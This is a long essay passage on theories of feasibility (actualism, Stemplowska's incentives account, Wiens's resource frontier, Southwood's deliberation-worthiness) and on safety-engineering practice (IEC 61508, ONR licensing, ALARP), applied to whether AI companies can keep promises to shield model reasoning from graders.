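Each view has an awkward consequence. Possibilism can direct people towards the worst result. If Procrastinate followed its advice, he would agree to do the review, never do it, and leave the student with nothing. Possibilism implies that he ought to agree even if far more than a job were at stake. A friend who knew him well would surely tell him to decline. Possibilists reply that advice can be good to give even if it is false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on his turning right,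 we should tell him to turn left. They also distinguish two obligations. Procrastinate ought to agree and do the review, but *given* that he won't do it, he ought to decline.

Actualism seems to let people off too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty by being unreliable. Jackson and Pargetter partly address this by holding that he ought to say no *and* that he ought to say yes and then write. This sounds contradictory, because he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation of why he can still do everything he ought. He ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that reason would no longer hold.

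Actualists must therefore deny that someone who ought to do two things together necessarily ought to do each of them. Although Estlund takes no side between actualists and possibilists, he supports the actualists on this point. He notes that it is good to have steak and steak sauce, but whether it's good to have the sauce depends on whether you will also have the steak.

Their position suits AI developers well. Suppose a company could train a powerful model and protect its graders throughout, but would in fact let the protection lapse halfway. It ought not to start, because starting would lead to an unprotected model. It also ought to start and keep the protection in place, if that would be best, so we can still criticise it for being a company that won't. Timmerman, who defends a mixed view called hybridism, similarly describes a practical "ought" that takes people's shortcomings into account.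 This "ought" can even require them to do something wrong now to prevent themselves from doing something worse later.

### How quickly persistence runs out

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, philosophers usually discuss these cases as if there were a fact about what the agent would do. Assessors have only probabilities. (*Probabilism*, a later contribution to the debate, develops a view for a future that is still open.)

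Suppose the outcome for the student is worth 10 if Procrastinate agrees to do the review and does it, 5 if he declines, and 0 if he agrees but doesn't do it. If p is his chance of finishing, agreeing is worth 10p on average, so he should agree only if p is above one half. To apply this to a company, we need to estimate p. In a long project, small chances of giving up along the way add up and lower it.

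Take a company that promises to keep the chain of thought away from its graders for three years. Each quarter there is a 5 per cent chance that it drops the effort, perhaps because a new team takes over the training software and nobody inherits the task. The figures are invented, but the method is general. The chance that the effort survives all twelve quarters is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

If the company would have a 90 per cent chance of success provided it persisted, and the chance of its persisting is 54 per cent, its overall chance is 0.54 × 0.9, or about 49 per cent. On the conditional account the task is highly feasible, with a score of 0.9, even though the company is slightly more likely to break its promise than to keep it.

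The result is very sensitive to the quarterly figure:

| Chance of dropping the effort each quarter | Chance that it lasts one year | Chance that it lasts three years | Overall chance of success over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Perfect engineering would raise the company's overall chance only from 49 to 54 per cent, while cutting the quarterly risk from 5 to 2 per cent would raise it to 71 per cent. The company should probably spend any extra money on making sure that the task always has an owner.

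The calculation assumes that the company never resumes an effort it has dropped. This is harmless here, because one lapse that exposes the reasoning to a grader already breaks a promise of "never", but it would be too pessimistic for a task the company can pick up again, such as finishing a report. The calculation also assumes that the company can't succeed by luck after it stops trying. This makes the estimate slightly too low, since a neglected safeguard sometimes keeps working for a while.

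The assumption that every company faces the same risk each quarter is more doubtful. Suppose half of all companies never give up and the other half have a 10 per cent chance of doing so each quarter. The average risk at the start is still 5 per cent, but about 64 per cent of the companies will last three years, compared with 54 per cent before. Lasting the first year is also now evidence about a company, because the chance that it is one that never gives up rises from 50 to about 60 per cent. But quiet quarters may be weak evidence of what a company will do in a quarter with a major launch. An assessor needs to know what could make a company stop, and whether it has faced that pressure yet.

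The required chance of success also depends on the stakes. Suppose training the model and keeping the safeguard intact is worth 10, not training it is worth 0, and training it but letting the safeguard lapse is worth −90. The company should then train the model only if its chance of keeping the safeguard intact is above 90 per cent. If the chance is 49 per cent, it should not start, even though it could do everything the promise requires.

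### When to assume the effort and when to predict it

Carey's distinction between blaming and planning settles most cases. A judge should assume sustained effort when assigning blame, but predict the actual effort when making a plan. Similarly, Jackson and Pargetter say that the right set of options to compare depends on "exactly which question you want the answer to", in a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009).

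The rule about blame does not apply to a developer that could not begin, like the company with the feuding founders. In that case the judge should ask who let the deadlock arise and whether anyone could have ended it.

Estlund thinks that selfishness never cancels a requirement, but he insists that we must predict what people will do when we make plans. He discusses an imaginary economy, taken from Joseph Carens, in which people work to earn as much as they can before tax even though taxes then make all incomes equal. Perhaps a just society would set up this system and comply with it. But setting it up would be a mistake if people would not comply, and Estlund calls institutional proposals that ignore how people will behave worthless. A regulator's plan that works only if every company stays vigilant for a decade has the same defect.

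The developer's own executives have to decide what they can settle today and predict the rest. Goldman came to think that a person is now able to do something later only if wanting now to do it would lead to its being done. By that standard Procrastinate can't do the review, because nothing he intends today will make him write it next month. Executives should apply the same test to their promise. They can assign an engineer this afternoon, so they should decide whether to do it rather than predict whether they will. They can't decide what their successors will care about in three years, so they should estimate that and include the estimate in what they tell the public.

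A company might also make shorter promises. If an effort has a 5 per cent risk of ending each quarter, it has an 81 per cent chance of lasting one year, so a one-year promise that the company must publicly renew is easier to keep than a three-year one. Renewal alone doesn't make the safeguard last longer, but it gives outsiders a fixed date on which to ask whether anyone is still doing the work.

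## Which rival accounts take the willingness to try into account?

On the conditional account, an action is highly feasible for anyone who would succeed if they tried, including people who could never bring themselves to try. Several philosophers have looked for a definition that avoids this result without excusing everyone who simply doesn't want to act. The most detailed attempt is Stemplowska's, which depends on whether any incentive would motivate the agent.

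### An incentive that would move the agent

Nobody yet has the neurological data that might separate people who are unwilling to act from those who are unable to, so Stemplowska offers a working test. In its simplest form, an action is feasible for an agent if there is some incentive under which the agent would try it and would probably succeed.

Most people would dance like a chicken in front of their boss for enough money and would manage it easily, so the dance is feasible for them. They might also attempt open-heart surgery for a large enough reward, but the patient would almost certainly die, so the surgery is not feasible for them. Staying awake is also not feasible for someone close to death from exhaustion, because no promised reward would get her to do it.

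This version is too simple, and Stemplowska amends it in several ways. There may be no incentive that would persuade you to commit a murder, but that doesn't make you unable to commit one. If someone refuses every incentive because she thinks an action is wrong, Stemplowska therefore counts the action as feasible for her as long as she would respond to an incentive if she didn't think so. This amendment doesn't apply to someone who has no objection to an action but is too terrified to do it for any reward. Stemplowska treats the two cases differently because phobias limit what people can do, whereas their convictions express who they are. The amendment also makes it easier to praise people for their restraint, since they deserve little credit for not doing what they couldn't have done.

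People can also respond inconsistently to incentives. Imagine a worker who will stay an extra hour for £1,000 nine times out of ten. The tenth time, for reasons outside her control, she can't bring herself to stay. No other incentive would persuade her, but whenever she stays, she finishes the work. If the definition required an incentive under which she *will* try, the extra hour would be infeasible for her, even though she is 90 per cent likely to work it if offered the money. Stemplowska thinks the worker has a slightly faulty ability, so the definition should require only an incentive under which she would *probably* try.

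Let I stand for the incentive, and T and S for trying and succeeding, as before. When success needs an attempt,

P(S|I) = P(T|I) × P(S|T and I).

For the worker, this is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Only the last factor affects *how* feasible the action is. If a colleague would respond to the same offer six times in ten, the extra hour is no less feasible for him, because he too always finishes once he starts. Stemplowska doesn't want degrees of feasibility to depend on enthusiasm. For example, she can kiss either her baby daughter or a frog, though she would much rather kiss her daughter.

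The remaining amendment to the test excludes incentives that supply knowledge the person lacks. Someone could escape from a building by pressing a stone that opens a secret passage, but she doesn't know the passage exists and would never think of touching the stone. Escape isn't feasible for her as things stand. If we offered her money to press the stone and escape, she would do it, but she would have learned how from the offer.

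A company can be in the same position. Suppose a debugging tool copies a model's reasoning into a file that the graders read, and nobody at the company has noticed. Any engineer would gladly switch the tool off for a bonus. But offering a bonus for switching off *that tool* would reveal the fault, so the engineer's response can't show that the company is able to protect its graders today. Searching for such faults may well be feasible for the company, and removing this one becomes feasible once the company has found it.

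With all the amendments in place, an action is feasible for an agent if and only if there is some incentive (or there would be, if the agent didn't regard the action as wrong) under which:

1. the agent would probably try;
2. the agent would probably succeed; and
3. the agent would not be relying on the offer itself for knowledge of how to do it.

Stemplowska (2020) argues in *The incentives account of feasibility* that Estlund's version of the conditional account is too permissive. On her view, if "ought" implies "feasible", we must reject some of the duties Estlund would accept. She adds that meeting the remaining duties would still make the world radically better.

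### Why imaginary incentives count

An incentive needs only to be conceivable for Stemplowska's purposes. Immortality and eternal beauty both count, though nobody has either to give.

This may seem too generous. Stemplowska considers someone who can't make herself approach a spider in normal circumstances, but would if her child's happiness were at stake. Stemplowska thinks this person is able to approach the spider all along, not only in an emergency, but that on an ordinary day approaching it isn't worth the distress.

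Stemplowska's argument relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between how difficult an action is and how costly it is. Taking a passenger by bicycle from Oxford to Heathrow is difficult but not costly if you like the passenger, while kissing a frog is easy but costs you a moment of disgust. Stemplowska holds that feasibility depends on difficulty. If someone would act once the costs and benefits changed, then only cost was stopping them, and the action was feasible from the start.

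The distinction between costly and difficult is useful for testing what companies say about safeguards. A company that could protect its graders only by postponing a release for three months may call the safeguard too difficult. If it would accept the same delay for a large enough payment, the delay is costly rather than difficult. The cost may still be a good reason to refuse, but then the company should argue that the safeguard isn't worth the delay.

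Counting unavailable incentives also lets Stemplowska maintain that she could dance like a chicken in front of her students, even if nobody could induce her to. The dance would be infeasible if only available incentives counted, but on her account it is feasible because she might do it in exchange for immortality.

Some refusals still fit the account badly. *The Concept of Feasibility*, a paper arguing that "feasibility" has many legitimate meanings, describes a person so stubbornly committed to a project of no particular moral value that no incentive would make him stop, though he could easily stop if he wanted to. He has no phobia and doesn't think that stopping would be wrong, so on Stemplowska's definition he is unable to stop. She discusses a similar case, a person who prefers climbing Everest to any other outcome. She says such people are hard to imagine, but accepts that it isn't feasible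 for them to give up the climb.

Combined with "ought implies can", this would mean that a company's founders have no duty to delay a launch if no incentive could persuade them to, while founders who would delay for a large enough incentive still have that duty. Few companies are likely to be so stubborn, but the implication is uncomfortable because stubbornness does not seem like a good reason to be released from an obligation.

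### Being able to act and being likely to

If the promise of immortality would persuade a company's directors to protect their graders, the directors are able to protect them. This doesn't show that they ever will, because nobody can make that promise.

Suppose that a company has a 0.02 chance of trying to do a task under its real incentives and a 0.95 chance under some imaginary incentive. In either case, it would have a 0.9 chance of success if it tried. The task is highly feasible on the incentives account, but the chance that the company will do it is 0.02 × 0.9, or about 2 per cent.

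Carey objects that, on both Estlund's and Stemplowska's accounts, an action can be feasible even when there is no chance that the agent will attempt it, so neither account can guide a plan that depends on the agent's cooperation. An investigator allocating blame can still fairly hold it against a company's directors that they would have acted for a big enough reward. But a regulator predicting what the company will do must consider only the incentives that someone can offer, and how strongly the company would respond to them.

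### Everyone's nose, next Tuesday

The conditional account has a further problem with groups, such as companies. Stemplowska imagines everyone on Earth who is physically able to touch their own nose doing so next Tuesday. Touching your nose is so easy that if everyone tried, they would very probably all succeed. On the conditional account, this is therefore more feasible than a football team's plan to score a goal, which often fails however hard the players try. By the same reasoning, people who want world peace should plan for everyone to treat each other kindly rather than for reform of the United Nations' peacekeeping force.

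The condition "if everyone tried" could not be met by Tuesday. One person can try to dance like a chicken just by deciding to, but billions of people have no way to decide together or even to hear about the idea in time. Stemplowska says that an account of feasibility should not include actions that depend on magic.

Her version for groups applies the same three conditions to every member. "An incentive" now means a set of incentives, one for each person whose action is part of the whole. Given those incentives, the members must be likely to try and likely to do all their parts. Each must also know how to perform the whole action, or at least know that her own part is needed, without learning it from the offer. The nose-touching example fails this last condition because billions of people could not know by next Tuesday that their part was needed.

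The requirement that the members would probably do *all* their parts is stricter than it looks. If ten engineers are each 90 per cent likely to do their parts, independently of one another, the chance that all ten will do so is only 35 per cent. To raise that chance to 50 per cent, each engineer would need to be about 93 per cent likely to do their parts.

The knowledge requirement is more lenient. Nobody has to understand the whole plan, and a person may know that her part is needed simply because someone has ordered her to do it. Stemplowska thinks that ending child prostitution may be feasible by this standard, because everyone involved may be able to know what they would have to do. Ending it is still extremely unlikely, given what some of those people want.

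A company has an advantage over humanity here, because its managers can tell people what to do, but they need to know whom to tell. Suppose four teams must each change something to keep the reasoning away from the graders, and nobody realises that the fourth team's file format matters. The company can't yet keep the reasoning away from the graders, even if all four teams are willing to help. One message to the fourth team might make it feasible.

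### Two doctors go golfing

Stemplowska tests her group account on a case from Estlund. A patient will die painlessly unless one doctor operates and another stitches the wound. Surgery without stitching would make the death agonising. Slice could operate and Patch could stitch, but each is going golfing whatever the other does. Slice would only cause pain by operating without Patch there, and Patch will have no wound to stitch because Slice won't operate. The patient dies, and many people feel that somebody must have done something wrong, but it is hard to say who.

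Estlund observes that three claims can't all be true: leaving the patient to die is wrong, every wrong involves somebody failing in an obligation, and neither doctor had an obligation to act differently. He doesn't settle which to give up. Stemplowska gives up the first, assuming that the doctors can't communicate and that each has good reason to expect the other to be absent. Neither can then know that his part is needed, so saving the patient isn't feasible for them. We may condemn a doctor who is pleased about the death or doesn't regret it, but we can't condemn him for not operating.

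She supports this with her example of two people who must press matching buttons. Each can press any button, and no reward would help them find the right one. The example isn't quite as clear as it seems, because two sensible people might both choose button 1 as the most obvious option without communicating. Their chance of a match would then be much better than one in a thousand.

The doctors' excuse also holds only if neither can bring in the other. Stemplowska agrees that Slice should not go golfing if he can bring Patch to the operating table, so he would lose the excuse if he had Patch's telephone number. Teams in the same company can nearly always reach each other. Suppose that the software team sees no point in separating out the reasoning until the grading team changes its input format, and the grading team sees no point in changing the format until the software team has separated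 out the reasoning. Each team is right about the other, but neither has the doctors' excuse, because either could call a meeting.

### What the stock of resources allows

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, instead treats willingness as a resource. He borrows the production possibility frontier from economics. This frontier separates the combinations of goods an economy can produce with its labour, capital and raw materials from those it can't. Wiens proposes a similar frontier for social and political outcomes.

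The simplest illustration is a shopping trip from the earlier paper by Wiens. You have $100, and three goods cost $5, $10 and $15. Buying three of the first, four of the second and three of the third is feasible because they cost exactly $100. Buying five of each is infeasible because they would cost $150. You could also buy twenty of the first good or ten of the second, but not both, since either purchase would use the whole $100.

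In politics, the budget includes technology, institutions, culture and motivation as well as money. Motivation covers what people can bring themselves to do given their fears, their prejudices and the incentives around them. People can partly convert one resource into another, for instance by spending money on incentives that make others more willing to cooperate. They can also invest resources now to have more later. Wiens calls a stock of resources *attainable* if we could reach it from our present one through conversions and investments open to us. An outcome is feasible only if some attainable stock would enable us to bring it about.

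A company's engineers might have twelve spare weeks, and its managers might tolerate two delays to the next release. Protecting the graders would take five weeks and cause one delay, and testing the new model properly would take six weeks and cause two. The engineers have time for both tasks, which need eleven weeks together, but the managers would not tolerate three delays. If the engineers could use the remaining week to convince the managers that a third delay was worthwhile, they would have converted time into motivation, and both tasks would be feasible. Nobody can measure patience in this way, and Wiens calls his own use of such units an "absurd idealization". The example still shows why we must add up the demands on motivation just as we do the demands on staff.

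People tend to overlook resources they have set aside for something else. In a variant of the shopping example, you have already spent $50 on goods you could resell for the same price. You still have $100 to work with, but if you are determined to keep the goods, you will probably think you have only $50. Wiens sees the same thing in a former official's claim that India could feasibly do little more about climate change, because the official took India's commitment to economic growth for granted. Similarly, a company with no engineers to spare for a safeguard has often assigned them to something it prefers.

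Wiens means to count reluctance as a lack of resources only when people find themselves incapable of choosing an action, so laziness alone shouldn't make an action infeasible. But he allows that good people can lack the necessary motivation because of their circumstances. If the stakes are high and nobody can assure them that others will cooperate, conscientious but cautious people may be unable to bring themselves to go first. He suggests that the breakdown of international economic cooperation between the two world wars was such a case.

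It is hard to say how many conversions the account should permit. *The Concept of Feasibility* argues that a limit of one would be too strict. A government might have to change public opinion to get more money for a policy, yet both steps could be easy. With no limit, almost anything becomes feasible. Some series of changes would surely give the United Kingdom a proportional electoral system, but there is a sense in which adopting one isn't feasible. A promise with a deadline largely avoids this problem, because only the conversions the company could complete in time matter.

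Wiens originally offered the account as a complete definition, but now treats it only as a necessary condition. The weaker claim is better, because an amateur surgeon with a full set of instruments has all the resources needed to succeed once by extraordinary luck, but can't operate reliably.

### What is worth deliberating about

Southwood (2022), in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, doubts that philosophers will settle these disputes by comparing definitions with their intuitions about the word "feasible", because competent speakers use it in too many ways. He suggests looking at what people use claims about feasibility for, and answers that they use them to decide which options to deliberate about.

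A surfer recovering from an accident might wonder whether to take up surfing again. The pleasure is a reason in favour, and the danger is a reason against. She has a decision to make only if surfing again is feasible, but its feasibility isn't a reason for or against it. Southwood notes that "ought implies can" doesn't explain this. If we can't eliminate poverty, deciding *not* to eliminate it would be just as odd as deciding to.

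In his view, we deliberate to determine what we will do by deciding what to do. An action is therefore not worth deliberating about if some insurmountable obstacle would stop us from doing it, deciding to do it, or doing it *as a result of* our decision. Hitting a bullseye a hundred times in a row while blindfolded fails for the last reason, because even if it happened, it would be a fluke that our decision had not determined. Whether an action is worth deliberating about depends on the facts rather than on what we believe about them. Rescuers who have good reason to think that trapped miners are alive can rationally plan how to save them, but if the miners are already dead, no decision can save them.

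Southwood uses this to argue against defining feasibility as plain probability. He will almost certainly never read the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, because a reliable friend has told him he would find them insufferably dull. It might be silly to deliberate about reading them, but he could, and if he decided to read them, he would be able to. Reading them is therefore feasible, even though it is very unlikely.

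The conditional account gives the right answer about Robbe-Grillet but the wrong one about Alarice. She is a world-class concert pianist who never plays "Chopsticks" because she associates it with something unspeakable that happened to her as a child. If she tried, she would play it perfectly, so the conditional account counts it as highly feasible for her. But she is psychologically incapable of deciding to play it, however much she deliberates, and Southwood concludes that playing it isn't feasible for her.

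Alarice resembles the man who couldn't touch the red sugar balls, but her case gives us a better argument. If the point of calling something feasible is to mark it as an option for the agent, then we have no reason to call playing "Chopsticks" feasible for her. This argument doesn't rely on a feeling that she "can't" play the piece, which defenders of the conditional account may not share.

We also don't have to find the agent sympathetic. Southwood considers a father who can't bring himself to care about his children's well-being. Most of us would hesitate to say that caring about it isn't feasible for him, but Southwood thinks this is because we doubt that he is truly incapable of it. If he is a sociopath who really can't care, he is in the same position as Alarice.

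Stemplowska's account gives the answers Southwood wants in both the musical and literary cases. Southwood would read Robbe-Grillet if someone threatened to burn down his house, while Alarice would refuse to play "Chopsticks" even under that threat. But he objects that the account seems arbitrary because it allows fear, but not moral conviction, to make an action infeasible. He suspects that we can justify this difference only if we already have a view about what is worth deliberating about.

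Southwood therefore suggests, rather tentatively, that being feasible is the same as being worth deliberating about in this sense, whatever mixture of probabilities and dispositions that may require. The required chance of success could then rise with the stakes. This flexibility makes the account hard to refute and hard to use. A regulator who asked how likely a safeguard must be to work would learn only that it must be likely enough for the company to deliberate about it. Southwood concedes that he hasn't addressed how feasibility changes over time or said explicitly whether it depends on what the agent knows, and both questions matter a great deal for promises about software that runs for years.

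The account is more helpful about organisations that can't make decisions. If the members of a group disagree intractably, deliberation won't produce a joint decision, so what they disagree about isn't feasible for them. That is the right result for the company whose two founders block all of each other's proposals. But an organisation can still deliberate about an option it merely dislikes. Southwood says that the US Republican Party, for example, could deliberate about adopting radical gun control. When people call this infeasible, they usually mean that the party couldn't do it while staying true to its values or winning elections.

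### Different judgements for different purposes

Carey accepts that we use claims about feasibility to choose what to deliberate about, but denies that this is their only use. Once we have several options, we ask which is more feasible, and we may choose between equally good plans on that basis. We also use such claims to assign blame, to predict what will happen, and sometimes to compare a proposal with something similar that has worked elsewhere.

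If different accounts suit different purposes, we don't need to choose one for all of them. Carey would use Estlund's or Stemplowska's account to allocate blame and the plain probability of success to make predictions. Wiens's account is suitable for working out what our resources permit and for finding precedents, and Southwood's for drawing up the list of options. We should first decide what we want the judgement for, and then choose the account that best serves that purpose. We should test an account used for prediction by the accuracy of its predictions, and one used to allocate blame by whether it fits our considered views about who deserves it.

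Southwood anticipated this kind of pluralism and rejected it. He says we often criticise people for not doing what was infeasible for them, for example when their own negligence made it infeasible. He infers that feasibility doesn't limit what people can be blamed for. Carey answers that such people could have acted differently earlier. This answer seems adequate, because we would be much less inclined to blame someone who had never had that chance.

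*The Concept of Feasibility* defends a similar conclusion with a different argument. It argues that when someone asks whether a thing is feasible, it is sensible to ask what is being held fixed. Suppose a small political party wants a participatory democracy. If it is deciding whether to seek a coalition in the present parliament, it should hold fixed the voting system, the other parties and current public opinion, and may well conclude that its goal is infeasible. If it is deciding whether to begin a long campaign of persuasion, it should not hold public opinion fixed, since that is what it hopes to change.

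Pluralism is probably the best position for anyone who has to assess a company, but it can be abused. A company might use the conditional account to justify a promise, because it would succeed if it tried, and then use the resource account to excuse breaking it, because its managers had no patience left. Both claims could be true, so an assessor should make the company specify in advance what it is holding fixed, and judge the excuse by the same standard as the promise.

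### A launch that nobody will delay

The accounts disagree most usefully about an agent that is able to act and has no moral objection to acting, but won't act no matter what anyone can offer.

Imagine a company that can keep its model's reasoning away from the graders only by delaying a launch by three months. The delay would give it a 0.9 chance of success, and its engineers know exactly what to do. The directors don't think a delay would be wrong, and they can reach decisions together, but they are afraid of falling behind. They would all vote for the delay if they were guaranteed that every competitor would wait too. Nobody can give them that guarantee, and nothing the company could do with its own money, staff or influence would change their minds.

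| Account | Is the safeguard feasible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional account | Yes | The company would have a 0.9 chance of success if it tried. |
| Incentives (Stemplowska) | Yes | A guarantee is conceivable and would move every director, and the engineers already know their parts. |
| Resources (Wiens) | Probably not | The company can't attain the willingness it needs. |
| Deliberation (Southwood) | Yes | The directors could vote for the delay, and their vote would determine what happened. |

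In Alarice's case the conditional account gave a different answer from the others, but here the resource account does. Wiens's answer is "probably no" rather than "no" because he excludes only what people are incapable of choosing. His example of cautious people who won't go first without assurance suggests that he would exclude the delay, but if the directors are merely reluctant, his answer should be yes. If they are so afraid that they can't vote for a delay under present conditions, Southwood's answer should change to no.

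An investigator who arrived after the launch could reasonably reject the directors' claim that they had been unable to wait. A regulator planning before the launch should expect them not to wait, despite the three favourable verdicts. Lending the company more engineers would barely help, because the directors wouldn't try even if they were certain to succeed. If the regulator could require every competitor to accept the same delay, the directors would have their guarantee. The company would then probably try, with a 0.9 chance of success.

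## How do safety engineers check that an organisation has the capability?

A safety engineer has to find out how likely a company would be to succeed if it tried, whereas a philosopher can stipulate a probability such as 0.9. Testing the finished product may be enough for simple equipment, but for anything complicated, engineers also inspect the organisation that made it, including its procedures, its staff and the people who check their work.

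### Mistakes and worn parts

Some equipment fails because a part wears out. The safety consultant Reeve (2014) explains in *Systematic Capability for Elements* that these random hardware failures occur at predictable rates, even though nobody can predict when a given part will fail. With records of ten thousand valves, an engineer can estimate how often such valves stick. Other failures are *systematic*, meaning they result from a mistake, such as an incomplete specification, a software bug or a botched repair. Reeve holds that engineers can't quantify these because they can't easily predict the events that lead to them.

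According to an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2022), designers in the 1970s worried mainly about worn parts, but mistakes mattered more as systems grew complex. The overview cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The main cause was the specification in 44 per cent of them, design and implementation in 15 per cent, installation in 6 per cent, later changes in 20 per cent, and operation and maintenance in 15 per cent. The first three, which account for about two thirds of the failures, were present before anyone switched the system on. The sample is small, but it suggests looking closely at who writes the specification and who approves changes to it.

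If a model's reasoning leaked to its graders, that would be a systematic failure, because training software doesn't wear out. For example, a debugging tool that copies the reasoning into a file the graders read will do so whenever someone turns it on, so a hundred clean runs with the tool off are no evidence that the first run with it on will be clean.

### What IEC 61508 asks for

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software, such as emergency shutdown systems and railway signals. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects it to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

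Engineers who follow the standard first work out what could go wrong and what must happen to prevent it. In one of IEC's examples, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The engineers then decide how dependable this safety function must be and assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has a target failure measure. For a function that acts only in an emergency, the targets are as follows.

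| Level | Factor by which the function reduces the risk | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

If an accident would otherwise kill someone about once in 10 years, a SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 makes that about once in 800 years. The valve in the example needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 150, which puts it in SIL 2.

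The standard also limits how low a failure rate anyone may claim for a single system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, sets the limit at one dangerous failure in 100,000 emergencies. For a system that works continuously, the limit is one in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. IEC considers these the best figures that relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

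Engineers can calculate how much of the failure rate comes from worn parts. For mistakes, the standard uses a grade called *systematic capability*, from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade measures confidence that a component is free enough of systematic failures for the matching SIL, provided the user follows the maker's safety manual. For instance, a temperature sensor with SC 2 is suitable for a SIL 2 function.

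A maker usually earns the grade by following a prescribed process from specification to maintenance. It can also argue that the component has proved itself in use, or take a separate route for software that already exists. The prescribed process includes tables of techniques that become more demanding as the SIL rises. For example, project management is mandatory at every level, but at SIL 1 the maker need only define responsibilities, schedule the work, train the staff and check for consistency after changes. At SIL 4, project management must be highly effective, with measures such as validation by people independent of the designers and strict control over which version of each part is in use. Evidence from past use is acceptable support up to SIL 3 but is not recommended at SIL 4, presumably because no realistic record is long enough.

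The standard treats mistakes and wear differently when components are combined. If two valves each stick once in 100 times, independently, both will stick once in 10,000 times, and with a third valve, all three will stick once in a million. But Reeve explains that combining components raises the grade for systematic capability by one at most, however many there are, and only if the maker can show that they are sufficiently independent. That seems right for AI companies too, because three engineers who check the graders' inputs against the same outdated list will all miss the same field.

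### Who does the work and who checks it

A good procedure is of little use to people who don't understand it, so IEC 61508 also covers staff competence. According to British guidance hosted by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, organisations need a system for establishing what their staff can do because they can no longer count on managers knowing this from long acquaintance. The same reasoning would apply to any AI company that has doubled in size in a year.

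Somebody independent then has to assess the result. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by a maker of industrial control systems, reproduces the standard's table of how independent the assessor must be. An independent person is enough for SIL 1. The requirement rises to an independent department and then, for SIL 4, to an independent organisation. Some industries are less strict. ABB's *Functional Safety Assessments* notes that the version of the standard for chemical and similar plants doesn't tie independence to the SIL, so it matters which standard an assessor has applied.

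Assessors need skills of their own. The *Competency framework for independent safety assessors* from the IET, a British engineering institution, lists document review, process audits and independent analysis, as well as the strength of character to stay independent. Much still depends on assessors' judgement, and Reeve says that assessing systematic capability requires some qualitative judgements.

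A safety engineer assessing the company that wants to keep reasoning away from its graders would begin with the specification. They would ask whether it lists every route by which text can reach a grader, including log files and debugging tools, and who besides its author checked the list. They would also ask who has to approve an engineer's change to the format of the model's output, and whether that person would recognise the danger.

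### When the regulator inspects the organisation

A company might pass such an assessment and lose half its engineers a few months later. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guards against this by making organisational capability a continuing condition of a nuclear site licence. *LC 36*, ONR's guidance for inspectors, explains that Licence Condition 36 requires an operator to maintain adequate money and staff for safe operation. The operator must also control any change to its organisation that may affect safety, and ONR can order it to halt such a change.

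The operator draws up a "nuclear baseline" of the posts, skills and staff numbers it needs to show that it has enough people. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) describes this as a formal expression of the "people safety case". The people in those posts must also realistically be able to do the work to the required standard, so operators have to allow for leave, sickness, training and other duties. Suppose a task takes 200 days of an engineer's time a year. An engineer who is available for 80 per cent of 220 working days has 176 days, or 88 if half of those go to other projects. The task then needs three such engineers, even if the organisation chart assigns it to one.

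Operators may use contractors, but they must keep enough expertise to specify the contractors' work, supervise it and judge the result. ONR calls this being an "intelligent customer". An AI company that buys its training software from a supplier would need the same expertise, or nobody in the company could tell what the graders receive.

An operator has to classify a proposed reorganisation by its importance for safety and justify it beforehand. Under these rules, the company that dismissed the engineers who checked its graders would have had to justify the dismissals first. Inspectors also watch for "salami slicing", in which managers make a large change through a series of small ones that each look harmless.

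ONR's inspectors consider willingness as well as ability. They look for indirect signs that an operator has become less able or less willing to pay for safety, such as persistent staff shortages, delayed maintenance and unfunded improvements. They also ask whether the board would delay a programme if problems arose with the organisation's capability. Inspectors can't tell from the signs alone whether an operator is unwilling or unable, so ONR's guide tells them to check for other explanations, such as a scarcity of qualified people.

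These checks can take years. In ONR's *LC36 organisational capability*, the regulator assessed the company behind the Hinkley Point C power station and concluded that its arrangements had the essential elements of a capable organisation. The regulator and the company had by then been discussing those arrangements for three years.

### Achievable at what cost?

British safety law usually requires people to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists prefer the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). People don't have to do everything they could, because reasonably practicable is "a narrower term than 'physically possible'", as the Court of Appeal put it in a remark quoted in the Health and Safety Executive's guidance, *ALARP "at a glance"*.

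The remark comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner can avoid the duty only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE says a company must adopt a measure unless its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits, so a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves is still compulsory.

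Suppose a company faces a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would do £50 million of harm. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, so a safeguard that halved the risk would prevent £250,000 of expected harm a year. If the safeguard cost £300,000 a year, the company would probably have to adopt it. If it cost £25 million a year, a hundred times the benefit, the company could probably refuse. It is hard to say at what cost between these figures the company could start to refuse, and HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance.

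On the conditional account, only P(S|T) matters. The ALARP test also depends on the safeguard's cost, C, and the value of the harm it would prevent if it worked, B. Roughly, the company must adopt the safeguard unless C is grossly greater than P(S|T) × B. A safeguard with a 0.95 chance of success may therefore fail the test because it is extremely expensive, and one with a 0.3 chance may pass because it takes an engineer only an afternoon.

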